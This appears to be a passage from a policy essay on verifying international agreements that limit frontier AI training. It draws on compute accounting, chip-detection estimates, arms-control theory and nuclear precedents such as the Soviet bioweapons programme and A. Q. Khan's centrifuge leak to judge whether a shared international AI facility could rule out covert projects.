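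Inspectors need to verify what the chips are doing as well as where they are. In compute accounting, the operator declares all the work its chips have done, and inspectors check whether enough capacity is left over for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that lawful work used 6.9 million of these, the remaining 300,000 are too few to complete a forbidden run of one million chip-hours there that month. However, someone could still complete the run by spreading it over four such months.

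Inspectors could check the declarations by repeating a random sample of the work. If 300 randomly chosen tasks all match their declarations, and repeating a task would always expose a false declaration, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the declarations are false. But they would need a computer that both sides trusted with secret models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

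*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises the main verification options into six layers. It considers agreements on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it does | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain, and insecure chips may need replacing |
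| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to estimate how much computing took place | They could fit existing chips, but need new methods of analysis and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Available soon, though much depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
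| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, though accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use already, but hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they are also the least independent of one another, since a small and loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Cheats could probably get around the other three until researchers had made substantial progress.

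Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government that cannot get a trustworthy signal from a chip can send someone to inspect the chip.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare different kinds of agreement. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms improve quickly. Even so, they judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They think states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme for verifying such rules would require special hardware in data centres and a computing centre that both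 sides had checked.

This comparison seems to favour a shared facility, but it does not address the ban on outside training that makes a facility exclusive. When Harack and colleagues call pooling verifiable, they mean that members can see whether the organisation is misusing the chips and money they gave it. Their evidence is that international institutions normally give their members this information, but it does not cover clusters that members keep at home. To enforce the ban, the facility would need many of the same tools as any other agreement on data centres, although each would be used to check something simpler.

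The record of nuclear inspections gives some reason for optimism about the tools. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest widely used verification systems had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones had missed undeclared facilities. All the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can quickly strengthen when they want to.

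### When access is itself dangerous

A state may reject an effective verification method because the inspectors would learn too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A government could make cheating visible by giving foreign inspectors full access, but the inspectors would also learn how to attack the country.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. If one leaves out the discounting of later gains, the first state keeps an agreement as long as

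[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much more a side gains by cheating successfully than by being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected loss, because the cheating side loses the reward if it is caught, or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known.

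Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, k is 1, G is 30 and λ is 10%. The watching state then needs at least an 11% chance of detecting a secret effort in each period. If the gain from cheating doubles to 60 and nothing else changes, it needs a 44% chance. If instead the effort becomes twice as likely to succeed, it needs about a 38% chance. A secret AI project that might quickly produce a large advantage would therefore require close monitoring.

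Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The inspected state's security requirement sets a maximum on access. If access reveals too much, the inspecting state may gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, which is not always the case.

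Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The security office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had to examine the people and places that kept him safe while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

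In other cases, negotiators found a level of access that both sides could accept. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but later realised it could not accept them on its own territory. From 1986 it proposed permanent access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations, but the United States considered the risk acceptable, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

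An international inspectorate might also help, because its staff could see everything and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to report cheating and to keep out member states' spies. Many of its staff would come from the countries that most want to know each other's secrets.

An exclusive facility would change both sides of this trade-off. Inspectors would need to see less at each data centre, which would make their access safer. But a secret project could be worth more to a country that cheats if every other country had closed its frontier laboratories, leaving only the shared facility to overtake. Goldstein and Salib want the facility to be far ahead of any rival, which would reduce the temptation to cheat.

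### Technologies that resist arms control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies to find out when this trade-off becomes unmanageable. They considered how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply integrated.

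Agreements have the worst prospects where both problems occur together, in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They place cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 there. The only agreement states have reached on any of these is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. The difficulty showed in 1978, when the United States wanted to ban anti-satellite weapons and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked it to include the Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it.

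Nuclear technology has only one of the two problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear plants are few and largely separate from the rest of the economy. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not expect the inspectors to learn much about the army. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

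Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems would differ mainly in their code, and governments would hesitate to show foreigners algorithms that many other weapons and products used. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

Their pessimism applies most directly to inspectors who have to separate military AI from civilian AI. An exclusive facility would avoid that problem for large training runs, since neither kind could lawfully be carried out elsewhere. It could not avoid the problem of integration, because a data centre that runs finished models may serve hospitals, banks and an air force in the same week, and even inspectors who came only to examine the wiring would have access to the building. A shared facility therefore takes AI part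 of the way out of the dead zone, but it requires a ban on private frontier development.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with acceptable access, governments have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number could have guaranteed that inspectors would discover a secret nuclear test. If seismologists had been unable to explain 50 tremors in a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three inspections would have given a 6% chance of visiting any particular one, and seven would have given 14%. These figures are illustrative, and real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors. Governments still had to decide whether such a chance would deter a cheat and whether a few undetected tests would matter. More inspections were not simply safer, because they also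 gave each side more opportunities to spy.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians use this kind of uncertainty. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating and called any remaining chance of it unacceptable. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences of being caught. Seismological evidence limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

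A ban on outside training would raise the same sort of dispute. Members would have to decide what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. They would also have to decide how to count a run spread over several countries, and when better algorithms had made the compute limit obsolete. Daley expects opponents to present some of their political objections as engineering requirements, which would let anyone who can imagine a new way to cheat call the whole agreement unverifiable.

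### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley also doubts that technical progress will simply make agreements easier. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A rival could learn how often a laboratory ran experiments from regular reports on chip use, and how reliable a country's computers were from records of breakdowns. It could combine this data with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research, and store it until a better AI system could extract more. A state that agrees to monitoring therefore has to consider what an adversary might learn from the data years later.

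This can set off a cycle. The inspected state fears spying and provides less data, so the other side is less certain that it is complying. The other side's politicians then demand a higher standard of proof, which requires closer monitoring and makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better analysis may recover some of the lost certainty, but it also increases what a rival can learn from each report. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave governments with less room for agreement.

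Daley proposes several measures to slow the cycle. The most important is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. The inspected state could then check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. The missile sensor of the 1980s was a physical device that did something similar. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but he considers it conjecture that anyone could do so for frontier computing against a determined state.

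Daley also wants a jointly trusted panel to test each claim that someone could cheat, using methods agreed in advance. The panel would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep the details secret, to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat. The two countries would test the monitoring technology together before their negotiating positions became fixed, as the seismologists had done. Finally, Daley wants checks during training, because discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model would be too late to serve as a warning. He also wants agreed responses to a violation, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to markets.

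An exclusive facility would remove some of the information that monitoring might leak, because a country that had closed its frontier laboratories would have no large experiments at home for a rival to track. By monitoring the country's remaining data centres, a rival would still learn how much computing power it could mobilise in a crisis.

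## Whether secret development outside the facility can be ruled out

Inspectors who find no forbidden training run have not proved that there is none. Supporters of a shared facility can reply that a project small enough to escape notice would also be too small to catch up. In steps, the argument is:

1. A frontier model takes a very large number of chips to build.
2. Nobody can hide that many chips.
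3. The shared facility has more chips than any project that someone could hide, and its methods are at least as good.
4. So no covert project can overtake the facility.

If the first two steps work, no secret frontier project can exist. The third is a fallback that keeps any secret project less advanced than the shared facility.

Goldstein and Salib rely on the third step alone. They propose no inspections to stop either government from secretly building a better model, but they expect their US-Chinese laboratory to acquire the world's largest stock of compute quickly. As long as the laboratory stays ahead, each government knows it is receiving the best models available, and a secret project would cost a lot and produce a worse one. The guarantee lasts only as long as the lead does, and members would have to judge that lead without being able to see the secret project they are comparing against.

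### How many chips a frontier model takes

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a long training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% of that rate is a reasonable assumption. At that lower rate, ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Each chip draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

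| H100 chips | Power | Run of 10²⁵ operations | Run of 10²⁶ | Run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

These times cover only the final training run. Developers also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, so a real project would take longer or need more chips. A government willing to wait a year or two could still accomplish a lot with 10,000 chips.

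A cluster of that size is not unusual. Scher and Thiergart put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a range of 335 to 1,325 and notes that this probably leaves out many corporate and Chinese sites. An inspectorate could visit a thousand sites, but smaller clusters could be in many more places. About 100 H100 chips can run on 0.1 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres are above that level, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

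Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. That threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of the few below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. These limits apply to single sites, and a project may have several.

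Electricity use is becoming a weaker guide to computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of chips doing about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If that trend continues, chips made four years after the H100 will do more than six times as much computing with the same power, and a 10-megawatt site full of them would match about 65,000 H100s. A hidden project could reach that level only by obtaining recent chips, which are easier to track.

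Sales records can also be used to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound. This bound is high, since a million H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in a month.

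Smuggling shows how large the errors in such counts can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Abecassis and colleagues had put China's entire capacity in October 2025 at only 231,000. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare under a treaty. But its treaty partners' initial estimate of how many chips it had to declare would be uncertain by several hundred thousand.

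The second step of the argument therefore holds for a project with many millions of chips but fails for one with tens of thousands. The evidence is unclear for projects between those sizes.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

Tens of thousands of hidden chips would matter little if a dangerous model needed millions. Treaty designers usually express their judgement of how much computation is dangerous as a limit on the operations in one training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four agreements that set such a limit and found bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Forethought's draft treaty sets the threshold for needing the organisation's approval at 10²⁷.

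Anthropic's figures suggest Forethought's limit is too high. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Any member could have trained one of those models at home without asking, using less than a tenth of the compute the limit allows. McCandlish warned that even a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their models may have taken more compute.

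The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the news was really bad for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that one of Anthropic's largest models had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that someone using the best methods of late 2026 could match it with 10²⁶. If he is right, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could train a matching model in about 290 days.

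Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Epoch AI estimates this effect by comparing the capabilities of successive models with the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took this approach and put the gain at about sixfold a year, while Scher and Thiergart used an older estimate of threefold.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ operations today, and that a hidden project can spend a year on its training run. The project would need about 79,000 H100 chips. If better algorithms cut the required computation sixfold each year, it would need 13,000 chips after one year and 2,200 after two. The number would fall below 10,000, the scale at which detection becomes much harder, after about fourteen months, or just under two years if the yearly reduction is threefold. This assumes that the project learns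 of improvements as they appear, which is realistic if researchers publish them or if the project's government belongs to the facility.

To keep pace with sixfold annual progress, Forethought's organisation would have to lower its limit from 10²⁷ to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in three years, and inspectors would have to watch more clusters each time the limit fell. The organisation would also have to know how fast algorithms were improving, which outsiders cannot easily measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. The staff of a shared facility would at least know how fast their own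 algorithms were improving.

Governments could instead limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures and discussing the drawbacks. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would not become outdated when algorithms improved. But inspectors cannot measure the loss of a model they have not found, so they would still have to look for chips to detect hidden projects.

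### A lead of two hundred to one

The third step of the argument holds only if the facility is large enough, and not every shared facility would be. Governments have promised EFAI computing time equal to about 11,400 chips, and a cluster that inspectors might miss could supply about as much. The leading companies together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so even a facility that took over all their chips would leave the rest in other hands, though mostly in data centres that outsiders know about.

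The delay from 2030 to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, would give a secret project ten years to catch up. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of these are used for AI research, so the open researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the secret project.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, this gap equals about three years of progress, since 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. If the secret project received every new method without having to develop it, it could do after three years what the open researchers could do at the start.

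The result depends less on the number of hidden chips than one might expect. The scenario's estimate is that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of 200 million H100 equivalents, that would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Hiding the smaller number would leave the open researchers with a 500-fold advantage, equal to three and a half years of progress, and hiding the larger would leave them with about a 36-fold advantage, equal to two years.

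A secret project may use new methods to reach the open researchers' earlier level, but if the open researchers use the same methods and have more chips, they will stay ahead. Their lead in chips may even widen. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the open researchers' stock grew at that rate while the secret project got no new chips, a 200-fold gap would become 500-fold within a year. This is some comfort to a government that worries only about its rank. But being ahead does not help a government that worries someone will secretly build a model able to design a pathogen, because the secret project only has to reach that level once.

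The facility's lead also shrinks whenever it pauses development. Both Forethought's project and MAGIC would pause for safety, but a secret project would not have to. During a long pause, it could use its own discoveries and any methods other researchers kept publishing. With a 200-fold advantage in compute, the facility could pause for about three years before losing its lead if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, and for longer if the pause slowed that progress. Goldstein and Salib's guarantee is harder to combine with a pause, since their laboratory makes cheating pointless only while it remains the best.

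Plan A tries to protect the lead by having the two governments slow down work on algorithms and let companies improve their models mainly by using more compute. A secret project can learn an algorithm from a publication, but it still has to obtain its own chips. Plan A also predicts that better ways of checking will expose most secret projects well before 2040. Relying on compute rather than algorithms looks harder in light of McCandlish's figures, which he used to attribute much of the recent gain in capabilities to algorithms. He also expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms.

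Many algorithmic gains appear only in very large training runs, which would favour the side with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts architecture might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A secret project with few chips could know about such a method but gain little from it. If its methods improved only threefold a year while the facility's improved sixfold, it would need almost five years to make up a 200-fold gap, and the facility would have moved much further ahead by then.

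Experiments with small models also suggest slower progress at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and datasets published between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or a little less than twofold a year. At that rate, closing a 200-fold gap would take more than eight years.

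But a run of 10¹⁹ operations is ten million times smaller than one of 10²⁶, which the 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A could complete in six days. Most of the methods behind the Claude models of 2026 would presumably work in a run of that larger size, because Anthropic used them at roughly that scale. The point about scale is therefore a weak reason not to fear the project that Plan A describes, though it is a good reason not to fear a secret project with a few hundred chips.

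### A shared base and a private addition

A secret project that had learned the facility's methods would still have to train its own models from scratch, unless it belonged to a member that also received the facility's models.

The argument that a secret team would not overtake the facility is strongest if the member takes home only methods. With 1/200 of the facility's chips, the team would need private discoveries that made it 200 times as efficient to catch up. That equals three years of progress at the sixfold rate, which whole companies achieve together, so a small isolated team would probably fail.

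If the member also holds the weights of the facility's finished model, its secret team can start from that model and needs computing power only for further training. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100 chips 290 days. Adding 1% to that training takes 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 chips could complete in 29 days. The member would then privately hold an improved version of the facility's model.

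Such an addition could matter a great deal. Kaplan notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code in the second stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results). A country could use the same technique to make the shared model better at finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared addresses this by limiting such later training to 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for a whole run.

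Goldstein and Salib's claim therefore needs a qualification. Their joint laboratory could remain the best in the world without having the best model, because either government could take the joint model and improve it in secret. The facility's next model might be better than the secret one, but that government would receive it too and could improve it in turn. Each government would suspect the other of doing this. They would still be in a race, but neither could fall behind by more than the other's secret improvements. That limit would make the race meaningfully safer if only large differences between models gave dangerous advantages, but it would help little if a small difference in one military skill could be decisive.

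The facility could let members use its models only through an interface it controls, provided nobody stole the weights. A member with a secret project would still benefit from belonging, because staff returning from the facility would know how much the secret project had to add. Other members would know nothing about that project.

### Two programmes that treaties did not stop

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a very large project does not necessarily come to light. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning these weapons in 1972 and expanded its programme soon afterwards. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The convention did not provide for inspectors, and foreigners who knew about a building could not easily tell what it was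 for.

The first strong clue to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

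Mutual suspicion helped keep the programme going. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991, and defected the following year. If he was typical, earlier visits might have removed one reason for the programme, though Soviet leaders had others.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA staff regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check its declared nuclear fuel. After Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the research took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

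Iraq's nuclear programme was exposed only because of the 1991 Gulf War. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader rights. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the next month, and in September inspectors found documents on weapon design. They learned more in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

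The United States had used this type of equipment to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it as wasteful, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to go back to it. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues had worried that inspectors would overlook a plant that worked on an unfamiliar principle, but in Iraq outsiders overlooked one whose principle had been public for decades. A secret AI project might likewise accept a slow or inefficient method that no company would choose. The physicist in charge of the Iraqi enrichment work, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had once worked at CERN. Although the method did not come from there, people who leave a shared laboratory keep the general skills they acquired in it.

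Neither the ban on biological weapons nor the inspection of Iraq is a fair test of an exclusive AI facility. The ban had no inspections, and inspectors in Iraq checked only what the government had declared. After Iraq, the IAEA obtained broader rights in many countries to ask about undeclared work and visit more places. AI projects also need chips that few companies make, whereas a biologist can grow anthrax from a tiny sample. But historians know only about the secret programmes that were eventually discovered, so nobody can calculate how often searches fail.

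The delays in detection are the most worrying part of the comparison. Outsiders took about seventeen years to learn the scale of the Soviet programme and about ten to discover the Iraqi one. At sixfold progress a year, a secret AI project could make up a 200-fold disadvantage in compute in three years, so inspectors would have to find it much sooner than outsiders found either of those programmes.

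### MIRI's answer to the fear of cheating

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has proposed an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence until it can be done safely. Critics object that a country such as China would sign and then start a secret project. MIRI replies that inspectors could keep any such project small, and that governments frightened enough to sign would also pose enough of a threat to deter cheating. Because its agreement involves no shared facility, there would be no leading project for a secret one to overtake, so monitoring would have to keep the secret project below a dangerous level.

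MIRI expects inspectors to find the great majority of existing chips and almost all new ones. It guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents, and that this number would fall as chips wore out. It thinks the number could probably be low enough not to be a major concern, but admits that this is hard to predict. One reason for caution is that the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about three days.

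MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Anyone doing a run above 10²² operations on monitored chips would have to tell inspectors, who could check that its code used only approved methods. A secret team could then test new ideas above that scale only on hidden chips. But one study that MIRI cites found that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, so limits on chips alone would stop only about a third of such work.

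MIRI would cover the rest by monitoring people. It suggests placing auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research, like the resident government inspectors at American nuclear power plants. It guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Keeping track of 500 people is manageable, but MIRI has not yet settled on a definition of the forbidden research, and its estimate assumes that people still do most of that research. MIRI warned that verification would become harder once AI systems could do research themselves, and McCandlish's comments suggest that they have begun to.

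The answer also depends on enforcement. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed they could destroy the AI infrastructure involved. MIRI thinks world leaders who shared even part of its fear that superintelligence would kill everyone would make such threats credibly and accept much more intrusive inspections. This is plausible, but leaders with that fear would also have little reason to cheat. A government that signed under pressure and privately thought the danger exaggerated might still take the risk if it expected to remain undetected, because members can only act against a project they have found.

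Some critics also argue that a world without frontier research would not know what a secret project could achieve. To find out, the international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they thought a cheat might have. MIRI is undecided about this idea. It sometimes compares it to ordinary security testing, and sometimes worries that the authorities would "chase a ghost off a cliff" by building the dangerous system themselves.

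A shared facility could test how capable a model a secret project could train, since it would already have the researchers and chips. It could give a team the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, a year, and all the methods that members knew. Inspectors could then base their threshold on the measured result instead of a trend in published models. They would have to repeat the test as methods improved, and allow for a secret team having thought of something the test team had not.

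## What members can leak, copy or seize

A shared facility might help its members look for secret projects elsewhere, but it also creates new dangers. Staff can take its methods home, though these are useful only to someone with the chips and time to train a model. A member or an outsider can steal the weights of a finished model, which are useful almost immediately. The host country can seize the site, send the foreigners away and keep the methods, weights and chips.

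Governments have run joint nuclear plants since the 1960s, and these offer good evidence about leaks of know-how and some about the risks of relying on a host. They are a poorer guide to the theft of model weights because enriched uranium, unlike weights, can't be copied.

### Sixteen days with the German designs

The best-known leak from a joint nuclear project began at a subcontractor. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. In May 1972 the Dutch subcontractor FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo with his employer's consent but without official clearance.

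Urenco required a joint commission of the three governments to approve any worker from a fourth country, which should have prevented this. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, records that nobody told the commission about Khan and that a security officer later had to retire as a result. Through a misunderstanding, Khan also received secret documents that his clearance did not cover. In late 1974 he spent 16 days translating German centrifuge designs. He took papers home, where his wife helped him translate, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings.

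India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Accounts differ on when he first came under suspicion. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence monitored Khan soon after he started work because he asked about matters outside his job. According to the British file, there were no grounds for suspicion before 1975. FDO moved him away from enrichment work in October 1975, and in December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

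Khan's list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the blueprints. Pakistani officials used it to buy the parts separately through agents and dummy companies, according to TIME's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Even so, Khan's laboratory, founded in July 1976, needed about 20 months to enrich any uranium, and Pakistan did not have enough for a weapon until the mid-1980s. An early American study, which the National Security Archive later published, had concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, and could do so faster with foreign help.

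A member whose own security has failed has good reason to tell its partners late and incompletely. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch, Britain's partners in Urenco, had waited four years to tell Britain about Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). She replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how well Dutch officials had understood those activities. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, the version given to the Dutch parliament left out the officials' conclusion, reached by July 1979, that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design.

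An AI facility's training methods could leak in much the same way, and contractors would again be a weak point. Intelsat for AGI, for example, would hire companies to develop its models, and those companies recruit worldwide. The thief would have less to build than Pakistan, which had to create an enrichment industry, because many countries already have thousands of AI chips in ordinary data centres. With stolen methods, 10,000 H100 chips could train a strong model within a year.

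### Schools and black boxes

Eurochemic's members shared their technology on purpose. Thirteen European governments founded the company in 1957 to build a plant at Mol in Belgium that would reprocess spent reactor fuel, extracting plutonium and unused uranium. Reprocessing can also supply plutonium for bombs. The plant opened in 1966. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) credits it with training many specialists and helping western European countries share the technology.

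Eurochemic's members used what they had learned from the joint plant to compete with it. According to Eurochemic's website, France and Germany left soon after the plant opened to develop industrial reprocessing themselves. The plant could handle at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year and could not compete with large national plants, so it stopped reprocessing in the mid-1970s. A shared AI facility that allowed members to run their own frontier laboratories could end the same way, with the strongest members leaving once they had learned enough.

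Of Eurochemic's thirteen members, only France built nuclear weapons, and it had tested one before the plant opened. Sweden and Switzerland had both considered building them. Most of the members that didn't were American allies or had other reasons to hold back, so their restraint is only weak evidence about what rivals would do with similar knowledge.

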